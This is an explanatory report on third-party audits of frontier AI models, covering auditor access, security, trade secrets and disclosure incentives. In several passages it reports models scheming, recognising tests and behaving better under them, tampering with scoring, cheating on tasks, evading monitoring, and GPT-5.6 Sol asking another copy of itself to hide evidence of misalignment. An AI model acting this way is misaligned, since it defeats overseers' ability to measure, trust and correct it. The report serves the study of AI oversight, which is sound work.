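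Their worked example applies this to a safety claim. A company says that its model schemes in at most 10 per cent of cases, and it schemes in 5 per cent of tests. If other evidence suggests that being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, then ED is −0.20 and the rate in ordinary use is 0.05 − (−0.20), or 25 per cent. The 20-point figure is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any figure. Increasing the number of independent runs from 1,000 to 100,000 would narrow the margin of error on the tested rate from about ±1.4 percentage points to about ±0.14, but the estimate would stay near 5 per cent rather than move towards 25.

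Deeper access is more promising than longer testing. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved under test as it did with real users. But they had created the fault themselves, and an auditor would have to do the same without knowing whether a fault existed. Logs of real use avoid the problem of test recognition more directly, and Chiodo recommends sampling models when they don't recognise that they are being observed. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this does not let anyone anticipate problems.

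Audits may also be limited in principle. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats an evaluator as someone who can tell some situations apart but not others. A model that makes finer distinctions than its evaluator, and knows which ones the evaluator misses, can give exactly the answers the evaluator expects, however thoroughly the evaluator tests it. A more discerning evaluator helps, but there may be none discerning enough for the most capable models. This result applies to evaluators who judge a model by the behaviour it chooses to show them. Training records and logs that the model cannot alter are a different kind of evidence, which is a reason to give auditors both.

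OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed this obvious misconduct and passed it on, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a company that catches clumsy deception may still miss careful deception. If future models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, since they may only have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that an ordinary test before release could never settle the matter, and that auditors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

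### Audits that go out of date

Companies could do more about delay than about any of the other limits. Giving a single audit more time would make the delay worse, because findings go out of date so quickly.

GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with public reports at least quarterly and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. It accepts periodic reviews only as a stopgap. Evaluators based permanently inside a company, with working access to each new model, would eliminate most of the delay.

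Even with full access, auditors can examine only models that already exist. A company deciding whether to train a larger model wants to know what that model will be able to do, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot reliably predict this. Developers have often assumed in their safety policies that milder warning signs will appear well before a dangerous skill does. But the skill could appear after the warning sign and before the next test, or both could appear at once. Continuous auditing would address only the first possibility.

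### Pass marks and people

METR used OpenAI's own definition of a "critical" level of ability to improve AI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that level. There was no public standard to use instead. Krywko found that no standard exists even for what makes an audit rigorous. The methods are also unsettled, and *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing practices suit agents badly, because agents act by themselves over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

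Better science can make the measurements more reliable, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and on whose behalf. An auditor with perfect information about Larch's assistant could report that it misleads customers once in 5,000 conversations, and people could still disagree about whether Larch should sell it.

Money and training could ease the shortage of auditors, but not quickly. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. That is a demanding standard for the few small non-profits that do most of the independent testing. Wider access will at first add to their work.

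### Why access is not evidence

In September 2026 several companies promised outsiders far more access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) took up the question of how to make sure that the results would be useful. Work by other researchers supplies premises for the claim in its title:

1. Evidence bears on a particular claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises readers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. Permission to look around a company answers none of these questions.
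2. An observation supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will produce the same clean result whether or not it is safe.
3. Somebody has to interpret what the auditor sees. Chiodo's million documents are access, and they become evidence when a qualified person knows which of them to read and what would count as a bad sign.
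4. Readers have to be able to judge the result. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks evaluators to disclose their methods, the nature of their access and the terms of the work.

If these premises are right, a company can give auditors full access without the public learning whether its models are safe. The second premise is the most troublesome because an auditor often can't tell whether it holds. But this doesn't justify withholding access. METR learned from OpenAI about the model's attempt to hide evidence, and an auditor with only customer access would probably never have found out.

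### Who has to prove what

Some critics think better evidence would not fix the audit system. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises its co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Alfour also objects that evaluation regimes reverse the burden of proof. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, he thinks developers should have to show that their work is safe before continuing. Currently, they can continue unless an outsider, who depends on them for access, shows that a particular model is dangerous.

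The limits of testing strengthen this objection. If tests can show danger but never its absence, a rule that lets developers proceed until someone finds danger will wrongly let them proceed whenever an auditor misses it.

Evaluators have several replies. METR calls its work on GPT-5.6 Sol an excellent step forward because it let both sides try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. Defenders add that a law requiring proof of safety would need people who could judge the proof, and that evaluators are building that expertise now. Apollo Research accepts part of the criticism. It says developers can continue safely only if they can confidently make its four claims about subversion, which puts the burden of proof back on the company.

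The two sides agree more on the science than on what should follow from it. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about extinction, value evaluations but say that nobody should rely on them as the main way to ensure safety. If developers of the most capable models had to prove safety tomorrow, they could not do so with today's tests, so a strict rule would amount to a halt. Alfour would probably welcome that. An evaluator who thinks a halt unlikely has reason to keep testing, as long as the tests don't make the public overconfident.

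### False assurance

The public can become overconfident without anyone lying. Suppose Larch's first auditor reports that it found no clear evidence of deception in three weeks of factual questions. Larch's press release says that independent auditors found no evidence of deception, a newspaper writes that the assistant passed an audit, and a hospital buys the assistant. Neither the press release nor the article mentions how little the auditor examined.

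Someone could do the same with GPT-5.6 Sol's results by quoting the 11.3 hours without the other two figures, or by repeating that METR did not think the model met the critical threshold without mentioning that METR had no robust measurement. METR stated the uncertainty in its summary and put its note on independence at the top of the page, the places where a hurried reader is most likely to look.

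GovAI wants every report to describe its scope and main limitations, and to say whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also have auditors rewrite the claim itself. If a model is found to behave differently under test, a claim that it can do something still holds, at least for the conditions in which it was seen to do it. A claim about how often the model misbehaves becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false. In their example, the auditor would drop the claim about ordinary use and report only that the model schemed in 5 per cent of cases in settings that resembled tests.

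Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the assessment around specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Readers can then see what the auditor tested and are less likely to mistake a verdict on one claim for a verdict on the company. But a company may offer only claims it is sure will be verified. Requiring every developer to address a fixed list of claims, such as Apollo's four, reduces this risk.

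All these remedies depend on people reading past the verdict, and many won't. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns equally against trusting evaluations and against ignoring them, but a headline has little room for a position in between. An auditor can also decline to give a verdict, which is much harder to misreport as a pass. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

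## Why companies restrict access

Companies state some of their reasons for limiting what auditors see, and outsiders infer others from what the companies stand to lose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, set out the industry's reasons in its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum supports outside assessment in what it calls appropriate contexts, as a complement to a company's own testing. But it wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, to protect training data and model weights. It also warns that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help someone defeat them, that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do this work securely and well.

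The minimum access an auditor needs is hard to set in advance, because nobody yet knows what is wrong. Larch's second auditor, for example, had no obvious need for the minutes of the release meeting until an engineer mentioned that she had raised the problem in March.

The Forum does endorse "open-ended assessment", but it uses the term narrowly. The assessor chooses the methods but may get only a representative version of the model and the existing documentation. By that definition, Larch could have called its first audit open-ended if it had let the auditor write the 2,000 questions.

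Lawsuits and embarrassment do not appear among the Forum's reasons. The evidence about those is more indirect.

### Theft of models and secrets

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. The thief can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Giving outsiders access increases the risk of theft, because attackers could bribe them or break into their laptops.

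*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes these risks in detail. The three wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on the views of 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and the security industry. They concede that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators.

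The closest example to a leak by an auditor is from 2023, when Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But an audit doesn't require handing out copies. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to copy data belonging to companies that had connected the chatbot to their customer records. An auditor with weak security could expose a developer in much the same way. Neither example involves an evaluator passing a developer's secrets to a competitor.

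Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access would help an attacker. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route. Some of their ratings are below.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
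| Query the model | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Read the training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High |
| Read test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

These are expert judgements about what could happen, with no figures for how often it does. They still give companies good reason to be careful with weights and training data, but much less reason to withhold interviews with staff or records of release decisions, which are not among the kinds of access that Hurel and colleagues rate. Hurel and colleagues oppose a blanket restriction and want protections matched to the threat each evaluation poses.

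Evaluators have security failures, and METR (2026) disclosed two of its own. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had written. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with an AI developer, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use so much computing that unusual spikes in use look normal, and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to check.

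In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished results accessible, including some from models that were not public. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

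The key stolen in March worked only for public models, because METR keeps its access to private ones separate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published the month before the theft, describes the precautions. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what a private model writes, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. By May this separation had broken down. Sensitive results were sitting in a database meant for harmless ones, and METR found out only because a stranger told it. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto a separate system, but a small non-profit that holds the secrets of several rival developers will remain an attractive target.

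Security measures can also keep auditors from examining the most relevant model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. The precaution was sensible, since the model had just helped to hack another company, but it prevented METR and Redwood Research from questioning the model they most needed to question.

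### Auditing without taking secrets away

The simplest safeguard is for auditors to work at the company's offices, on the company's computers. The weights and logs then stay in the building, and the company can record what the auditors open. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that suit this arrangement, including blocking data exports, security screening for auditors and passwords that expire automatically.

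On-site work requires the company to provide desks, computing power and staff time to answer questions. Auditors can't use some of their own tools on site, and the company can watch them. The company also has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, because an auditor can still remember a secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that auditors also have secrets to protect, and that this problem gets too little attention. A company that sees the test questions can train its model on them. They compare this to Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut back the pollution controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen could hardly have done this without knowing the test procedure in detail.

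They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. The two sides have a privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

which means that the evaluator needs at least one thing that the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅ as well, where P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide and R_M is what the owner needs to know. At Larch, the training data would fall in the first overlap. The auditor's test questions could fall in the second, because Larch may want to watch the queries to make sure that nobody is using them to copy the model.

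Most evaluators query a model through its developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some companies offer to delete these records, but evaluators can't easily check that they do. The makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

A secure enclave could in principle protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. An audit inside one would go roughly like this:

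1. The company and the auditor inspect the program that will run the test, and both approve it.
2. The chip issues a signed certificate that it is running that program and no other.
3. The company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only what both sides have agreed to release, such as a score.

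Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this technique in 2024. Their version could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture (its internal design), though not its weights. Bucknall and colleagues consider the technique promising but at an early stage. Frontier models run on many chips at once, which makes the technique harder to engineer. Hurel and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes.

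Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions much better than an open-ended inquiry. An auditor who wants to know why a score is low has to read transcripts, and each transcript that leaves the enclave may reveal something the company wanted to hide. An enclave also doesn't prove that the model inside is the one on sale, or that the company has handed over all its logs. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model a unique label, which would identify the version tested without revealing how it works.

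Two other approaches could provide mutual privacy. One is to use an intermediary who sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the company must give up some control and everyone must trust the intermediary. The other is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proposals for using them in AI audits assume that the company can see the whole audit, so they protect only the company. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company isn't recording an evaluator's queries.

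Hiding the auditor's methods from the company also has a drawback. After an early evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known how they worked. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead tell evaluators more about the model. The evaluators might then waste time rediscovering things the company already knew, which Bucknall and colleagues think is acceptable for the sake of independence.

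### Trade secrets and competition

A competitor that learns how a developer trained its model may be able to build a similar one without stealing the weights. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture but withheld GPT-4's, citing "the competitive landscape".

Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret that cut training costs by a fifth would give a company a lead of about two and a half months (8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6). That lead matters when rivals release new models every few months, but it fades quickly, so delaying publication of the sensitive parts of an audit would protect most of the secret's value.

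Even modest access can reveal details of a model's design. Researchers have used the word probabilities from a commercial model to work out one of its internal dimensions. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could manage this risk, since the company knows who the auditor is and can sue them.

An auditor who works for several rivals could also accidentally reveal confidential information in conversation. METR uses mock interrogations to train new staff to avoid this. It tells them never to remark that one company has nothing close to another's capabilities, and warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal something. The same policy also limits what the public learns, because staff may not comment on a company based on what they learned in confidence, except in official communications.

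The risk an audit poses to trade secrets depends on what it examines. An auditor can find out whether managers ignored a warning without seeing any secret that a competitor would pay for. But inspecting training data, as Apollo Research proposes, would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. In that case, letting auditors read the material on site is probably the best compromise available now.

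### Users' privacy

Logs of real use are among an auditor's best sources, but they contain private information, because customers ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. An auditor who loses a copy of the logs could expose people who never agreed to the audit. Training data raises the same problem when a company takes it from its other services, as Google can with YouTube and Meta with Facebook. Bucknall and colleagues note that European data protection law may also restrict the transfer of such data. Neither their paper nor the one by Hurel and colleagues gives an example of an AI auditor exposing users' data.

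Auditors seldom need to know who the customers are. The company can remove names from conversations and let auditors read a sample on its premises, although a long conversation may still reveal who wrote it. Or the company can run the auditor's search program itself and return only totals. Trask and colleagues proposed such a system in 2023, in which the company reads and approves each program before running it. This protects customers but also lets the company block any search.

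Customer privacy does not explain every refusal. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company had failed to release logs of the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July. The attack on Hugging Face arose in OpenAI's own tests, so those logs probably contain little or no customer data. OpenAI might still object on security grounds that the logs would help others repeat the hack, but letting an auditor read them on site would largely address that concern.

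### Findings that end up in court

An auditor's written findings can become evidence against a company. Suppose an auditor tells a company that its assistant misleads customers, and the company keeps selling it. A customer who later sues can use the report to show that the company knew. Without the report, the customer would have to prove this from the company's internal records, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer that nobody write a report.

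Members of Congress have already used OpenAI's own disclosures to criticize it. After OpenAI acknowledged that its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had deployed a model "knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability". In his letter, Casar likewise complained that OpenAI's answers to his earlier questions revealed "significant security errors".

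Companies sometimes try to keep an investigation confidential by commissioning it through their lawyers. American law generally keeps a company's confidential requests for legal advice out of court and gives some protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit, but neither protection is certain to cover an auditor's work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it for the bank. Showing a protected report to outsiders can also forfeit the protection. An audit under legal privilege may therefore make managers more candid with the auditor, but it does little for the public, who can't read it.

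An audit can also expose companies with public shareholders to lawsuits, because American securities law forbids them to mislead investors about facts that matter to an investment decision. If an auditor finds that Larch's monitoring misses half of all simulated attacks, and Larch keeps telling investors that its monitoring is robust, shareholders may sue when they learn of the finding. The offence is the misleading statement, so Larch can avoid it by correcting what it tells investors. An audit can also help Larch in court as evidence that it took reasonable care, provided it acted on the findings.

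Bucknall and colleagues infer that a company may keep its training data secret partly to defend itself against claims that it infringed copyright or mishandled personal data. A safety auditor could agree not to report on copyright, but a court might still order the auditor to hand over its notes. It is hard to judge how much these legal concerns affect companies' decisions, because companies rarely publish the legal advice they receive.

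### Staff time and delay

Someone at the company has to find the documents, explain them and set up the auditor's accounts, and the people who can do this well are often the ones the company can least spare. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors' methods vary in quality and that few people have both testing skills and knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons. A developer may therefore spend weeks helping an auditor who finds nothing useful.

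The direct costs look small compared with a frontier developer's budget. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. The Forum itself suggests saving effort by repeating only the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold.

Delay could be a bigger problem for companies. The lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels requires at least 20 working days, and a company in a close race may not want to hold back a finished model for that long. But the delay depends largely on when the auditors start. The Forum thinks that open-ended assessments are most valuable on models that a company is about to release or has already released, because the results then reflect the real product. Waiting for an auditor is also most disruptive at that stage. Auditors who start with checkpoints before the model is finished, as Apollo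 suggests, avoid most of that wait, though they must still check at the end that their findings hold for the final model.

### Embarrassment, and when silence pays

A company that turns auditors away for fear of embarrassment is unlikely to admit it, so outsiders can only infer this motive. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the most commercially useful version of a model may not do best in an audit, which gives a company a reason to show auditors a different version. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR staff attack their monitoring systems in 2026, and METR announced that it had found new weaknesses in both. Companies may be less concerned about faults they can fix.

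Economists have a theory of when sellers benefit from withholding information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, nearly all of them will. Sellers with the best goods disclose first, and buyers then think less of those who remain silent. This gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to disclose, and the process repeats. In 1982 Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure, which stops the process before the sellers with the worst goods disclose.

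Suppose that firms' quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and that disclosure costs c. If every firm below some threshold t stays silent, the silent firms' average quality is t/2, and that is what buyers pay them. A firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing by disclosing, so

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c

With c = 0.1, firms disclose if q is at least 0.2, and the worst fifth stay silent. The market would get there in stages:

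| Stage | Average quality of silent firms | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| At first, when all are silent | 0.50 | Above 0.60 |
| Second | 0.30 | Above 0.40 |
| Third | 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | Above 0.25 |
| In the end | 0.10 | Above 0.20 |

Under the theory, no company discloses if the cost of disclosure is 0.5 or more. The theory describes AI rather badly. If it described AI well, making audits cheaper and safer for companies, such as through better enclaves, would persuade most of them to accept audits without any law, and a company that still refused would be one of the worst.

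The main problem is that a firm may not know what an auditor will find. If no firm knows its own quality, buyers learn nothing from a refusal, and a firm that refuses an audit gets the average price of 0.5. A firm that agrees can expect the same average price minus the audit's cost of 0.1, so it refuses. Firms that don't know their quality also make it easier for firms that know they are bad to stay silent. Suppose that half of all firms know their quality and the other half have nothing to disclose. Even when disclosure is free, a firm that knows its quality will stay silent if q is below about 0.41 (the solution of t² + 2t − 1 = 0), because buyers may mistake it for a firm that doesn't know. This also gives a company a reason to want a say over publication, since it can then learn its quality before deciding whether to disclose it.

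The theory also assumes that buyers pay for quality, but AI buyers pay mainly for what a model can do. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. If the price reflects only a quarter of any difference in safety, the threshold becomes 2c/0.25. At the same cost of 0.1, that is 0.8, so the bottom 80 per cent of firms stay silent.

Two further assumptions fail only partly. The first is that buyers believe what a company discloses. If a model can recognise tests, a clean audit should raise buyers' opinion of it only a little, so the company gains less from being audited. The second is that disclosure has the same downside for every firm, which is unlikely. The company with the most valuable trade secrets has the most to lose from an audit, so it may refuse because it is ahead technically, not because its safety is poor.

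A company's refusal to give auditors access is weak evidence that it has something to hide. Competition for customers probably won't persuade most developers to grant that access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company that has agreed to an audit can still limit it informally if its employees are afraid to talk to the auditor. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this worry. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

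According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company denies. OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

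The three give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that it was for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but IT staff never completed the request. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

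Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and the three have an interest in defending their own version. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what an audit requires, particularly if nobody has written down what staff may tell the auditor.

The letter claims that the dismissals, and the way the company communicated them, have left current employees "afraid to speak". It also raises the concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". So far these are predictions by people with a grievance, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested them. METR's report on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring came out on 22 October,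 three weeks after news of the dismissals, so the company had not stopped METR from publishing altogether.

Employees' fear of saying too much could weaken an audit even if it is mistaken. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. An engineer who watched that happen may answer an auditor's questions correctly but volunteer nothing. A company could easily promise in writing that staff may answer an auditor's questions, and list the few subjects they must clear first. This would protect its secrets better than leaving each employee to guess what is allowed.

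## Access offered from outside the company

Most third-party auditors work from outside the company, so they never get to question its engineers. Some test a model over the internet before its release. Others check the reasoning in the company's own risk report. A much larger group has no agreement with the company and works from ordinary customer accounts.

### Testing a model before its release

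Pre-release testing by outside groups nearly stopped after early 2023. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of that year, but a 2024 survey of the leading developers' public statements found no sign that METR had received special access since. The only recent case the survey found of a company sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator was Google giving the British government's institute minimal access. Google also said it had let outside groups query a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the option to turn its safety filters down or off.

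Companies said that such testing was hard to arrange. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and Anthropic said that working with METR had taken significant science and engineering support. Someone who took part in that work blamed more mundane problems, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while the testers needed a steady connection, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. By this account, sharing a model is easy once the connection exists.

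By 2025 some companies had made outside testing routine. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers about the testing of their latest models. OpenAI, answering about its o3 model, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said they had commissioned outside tests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had not.

| | OpenAI | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|
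| Testers | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British government institutes | Organisations it preferred not to name |
| Deepest access | A version that answers any request, with no filters | The model with its safety filters switched off |
| Longest test | Between two and three weeks | Between three and five weeks |
| Number of queries | More than customers get, but capped | Unlimited |
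| Records of the testers' queries | Deleted on request, where technically possible | Kept only if the testers agree |
| Publication of pre-release findings | OpenAI reviews them first | Varies, from no approval to company review |

Zhipu's terms look more generous, but its answer is hard to check. Although it ticked the box for testing already commissioned, it wrote that it "intend[s]" to share the model with certain organisations. The testers are not named, so nobody can ask them what they were able to do.

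OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside laboratories received early checkpoints and some of the company's own results, so they knew what improvements to look for. Those testing whether the model would help with biological weapons or hacking used versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also asked panels of specialists to try their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice.

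OpenAI calls the laboratories' work "open-ended testing", meaning that outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. This gives them a freedom that Larch's first auditor, who had to use Larch's questions, lacked. But if a team testing for hacking skill finds something odd in a transcript, it has no right to look into the company's monitoring as a result. The Frontier Model Forum uses "open-ended" in the same narrow sense.

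### Fifteen days with o3

Such an arrangement can produce results quickly, as METR's testing of o3 in the spring of 2025 shows. According to OpenAI's published safety account of the model, the work took 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and caught the model cheating in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

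That was a useful result for two weeks' work, but METR complained in its report that it had had relatively little time and had tested o3 only with simple supporting software. It expected more effort to bring out higher performance. OpenAI's summary of METR's findings gave the number of days the evaluation took but omitted the complaint. It did include METR's view that tests of a fully trained model give only limited assurance.

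Other testers had similar worries. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3. A former technical employee also criticised testing checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automated testing had helped it find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps with existing tests, but METR's complaint was about the time needed to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. Fifteen days is well short of the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues set as the minimum for even their lowest level of access.

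METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but a further problem was that such behaviour might not show there. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account that detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

### What evaluators gained after o3

OpenAI let METR read the reasoning of its next major model, GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to search it for problems. The search found many cases of cheating and helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was unlikely to be hiding its abilities. OpenAI also completed an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed the company to confirm before it could trust its measurements.

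OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of what evaluators have since learned from such records. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had cheated. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, and the model still answered correctly. This result became less reassuring when Apollo read the model's reasoning, which showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

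Evaluators also need enough computing power. When the British AI Security Institute raised its budget for one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. The advice addresses METR's complaint about simple software, but it also gives OpenAI influence over how outsiders test its models, so evaluators need the freedom to go beyond the recommended set-up.

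The terms of publication have improved less. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which allow them to use their work for research but require OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such checks.

The contract language is much broader than that description. Everything a tester discovers with a non-public model is confidential, and these models include "versions and snapshots" that the public doesn't have at the time of publication. Read literally, this means a tester who finds a fault in an early checkpoint still needs permission to describe it after the finished model is on sale, because the checkpoint itself was never released. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester could not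 freely tell readers about the restriction. The published reports suggest that OpenAI has not fully enforced these rights. But it kept them, and METR was still warning about OpenAI's legal power over METR's conclusions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

### Checking the company's reasoning

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous the models could become if a criminal fine-tuned them. The test was too large for most organisations outside the big developers to run, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final experiment in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

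Anthropic has applied the same idea to whole risk reports. In early 2026 it wrote one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic set out eight ways this might happen, gave reasons for thinking each unlikely, and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR, an outside organization, checked that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

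On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft that included five passages Anthropic intended to keep from the public. The METR team also received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and could draw on METR's own measurements of the model. METR and Anthropic discussed the material in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document.

METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. One concerned a scan Anthropic had used to look for training tasks that rewarded the model for seeking power. METR at first considered the published evidence significantly lacking. Anthropic then sent further results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced its objection to a minor one.

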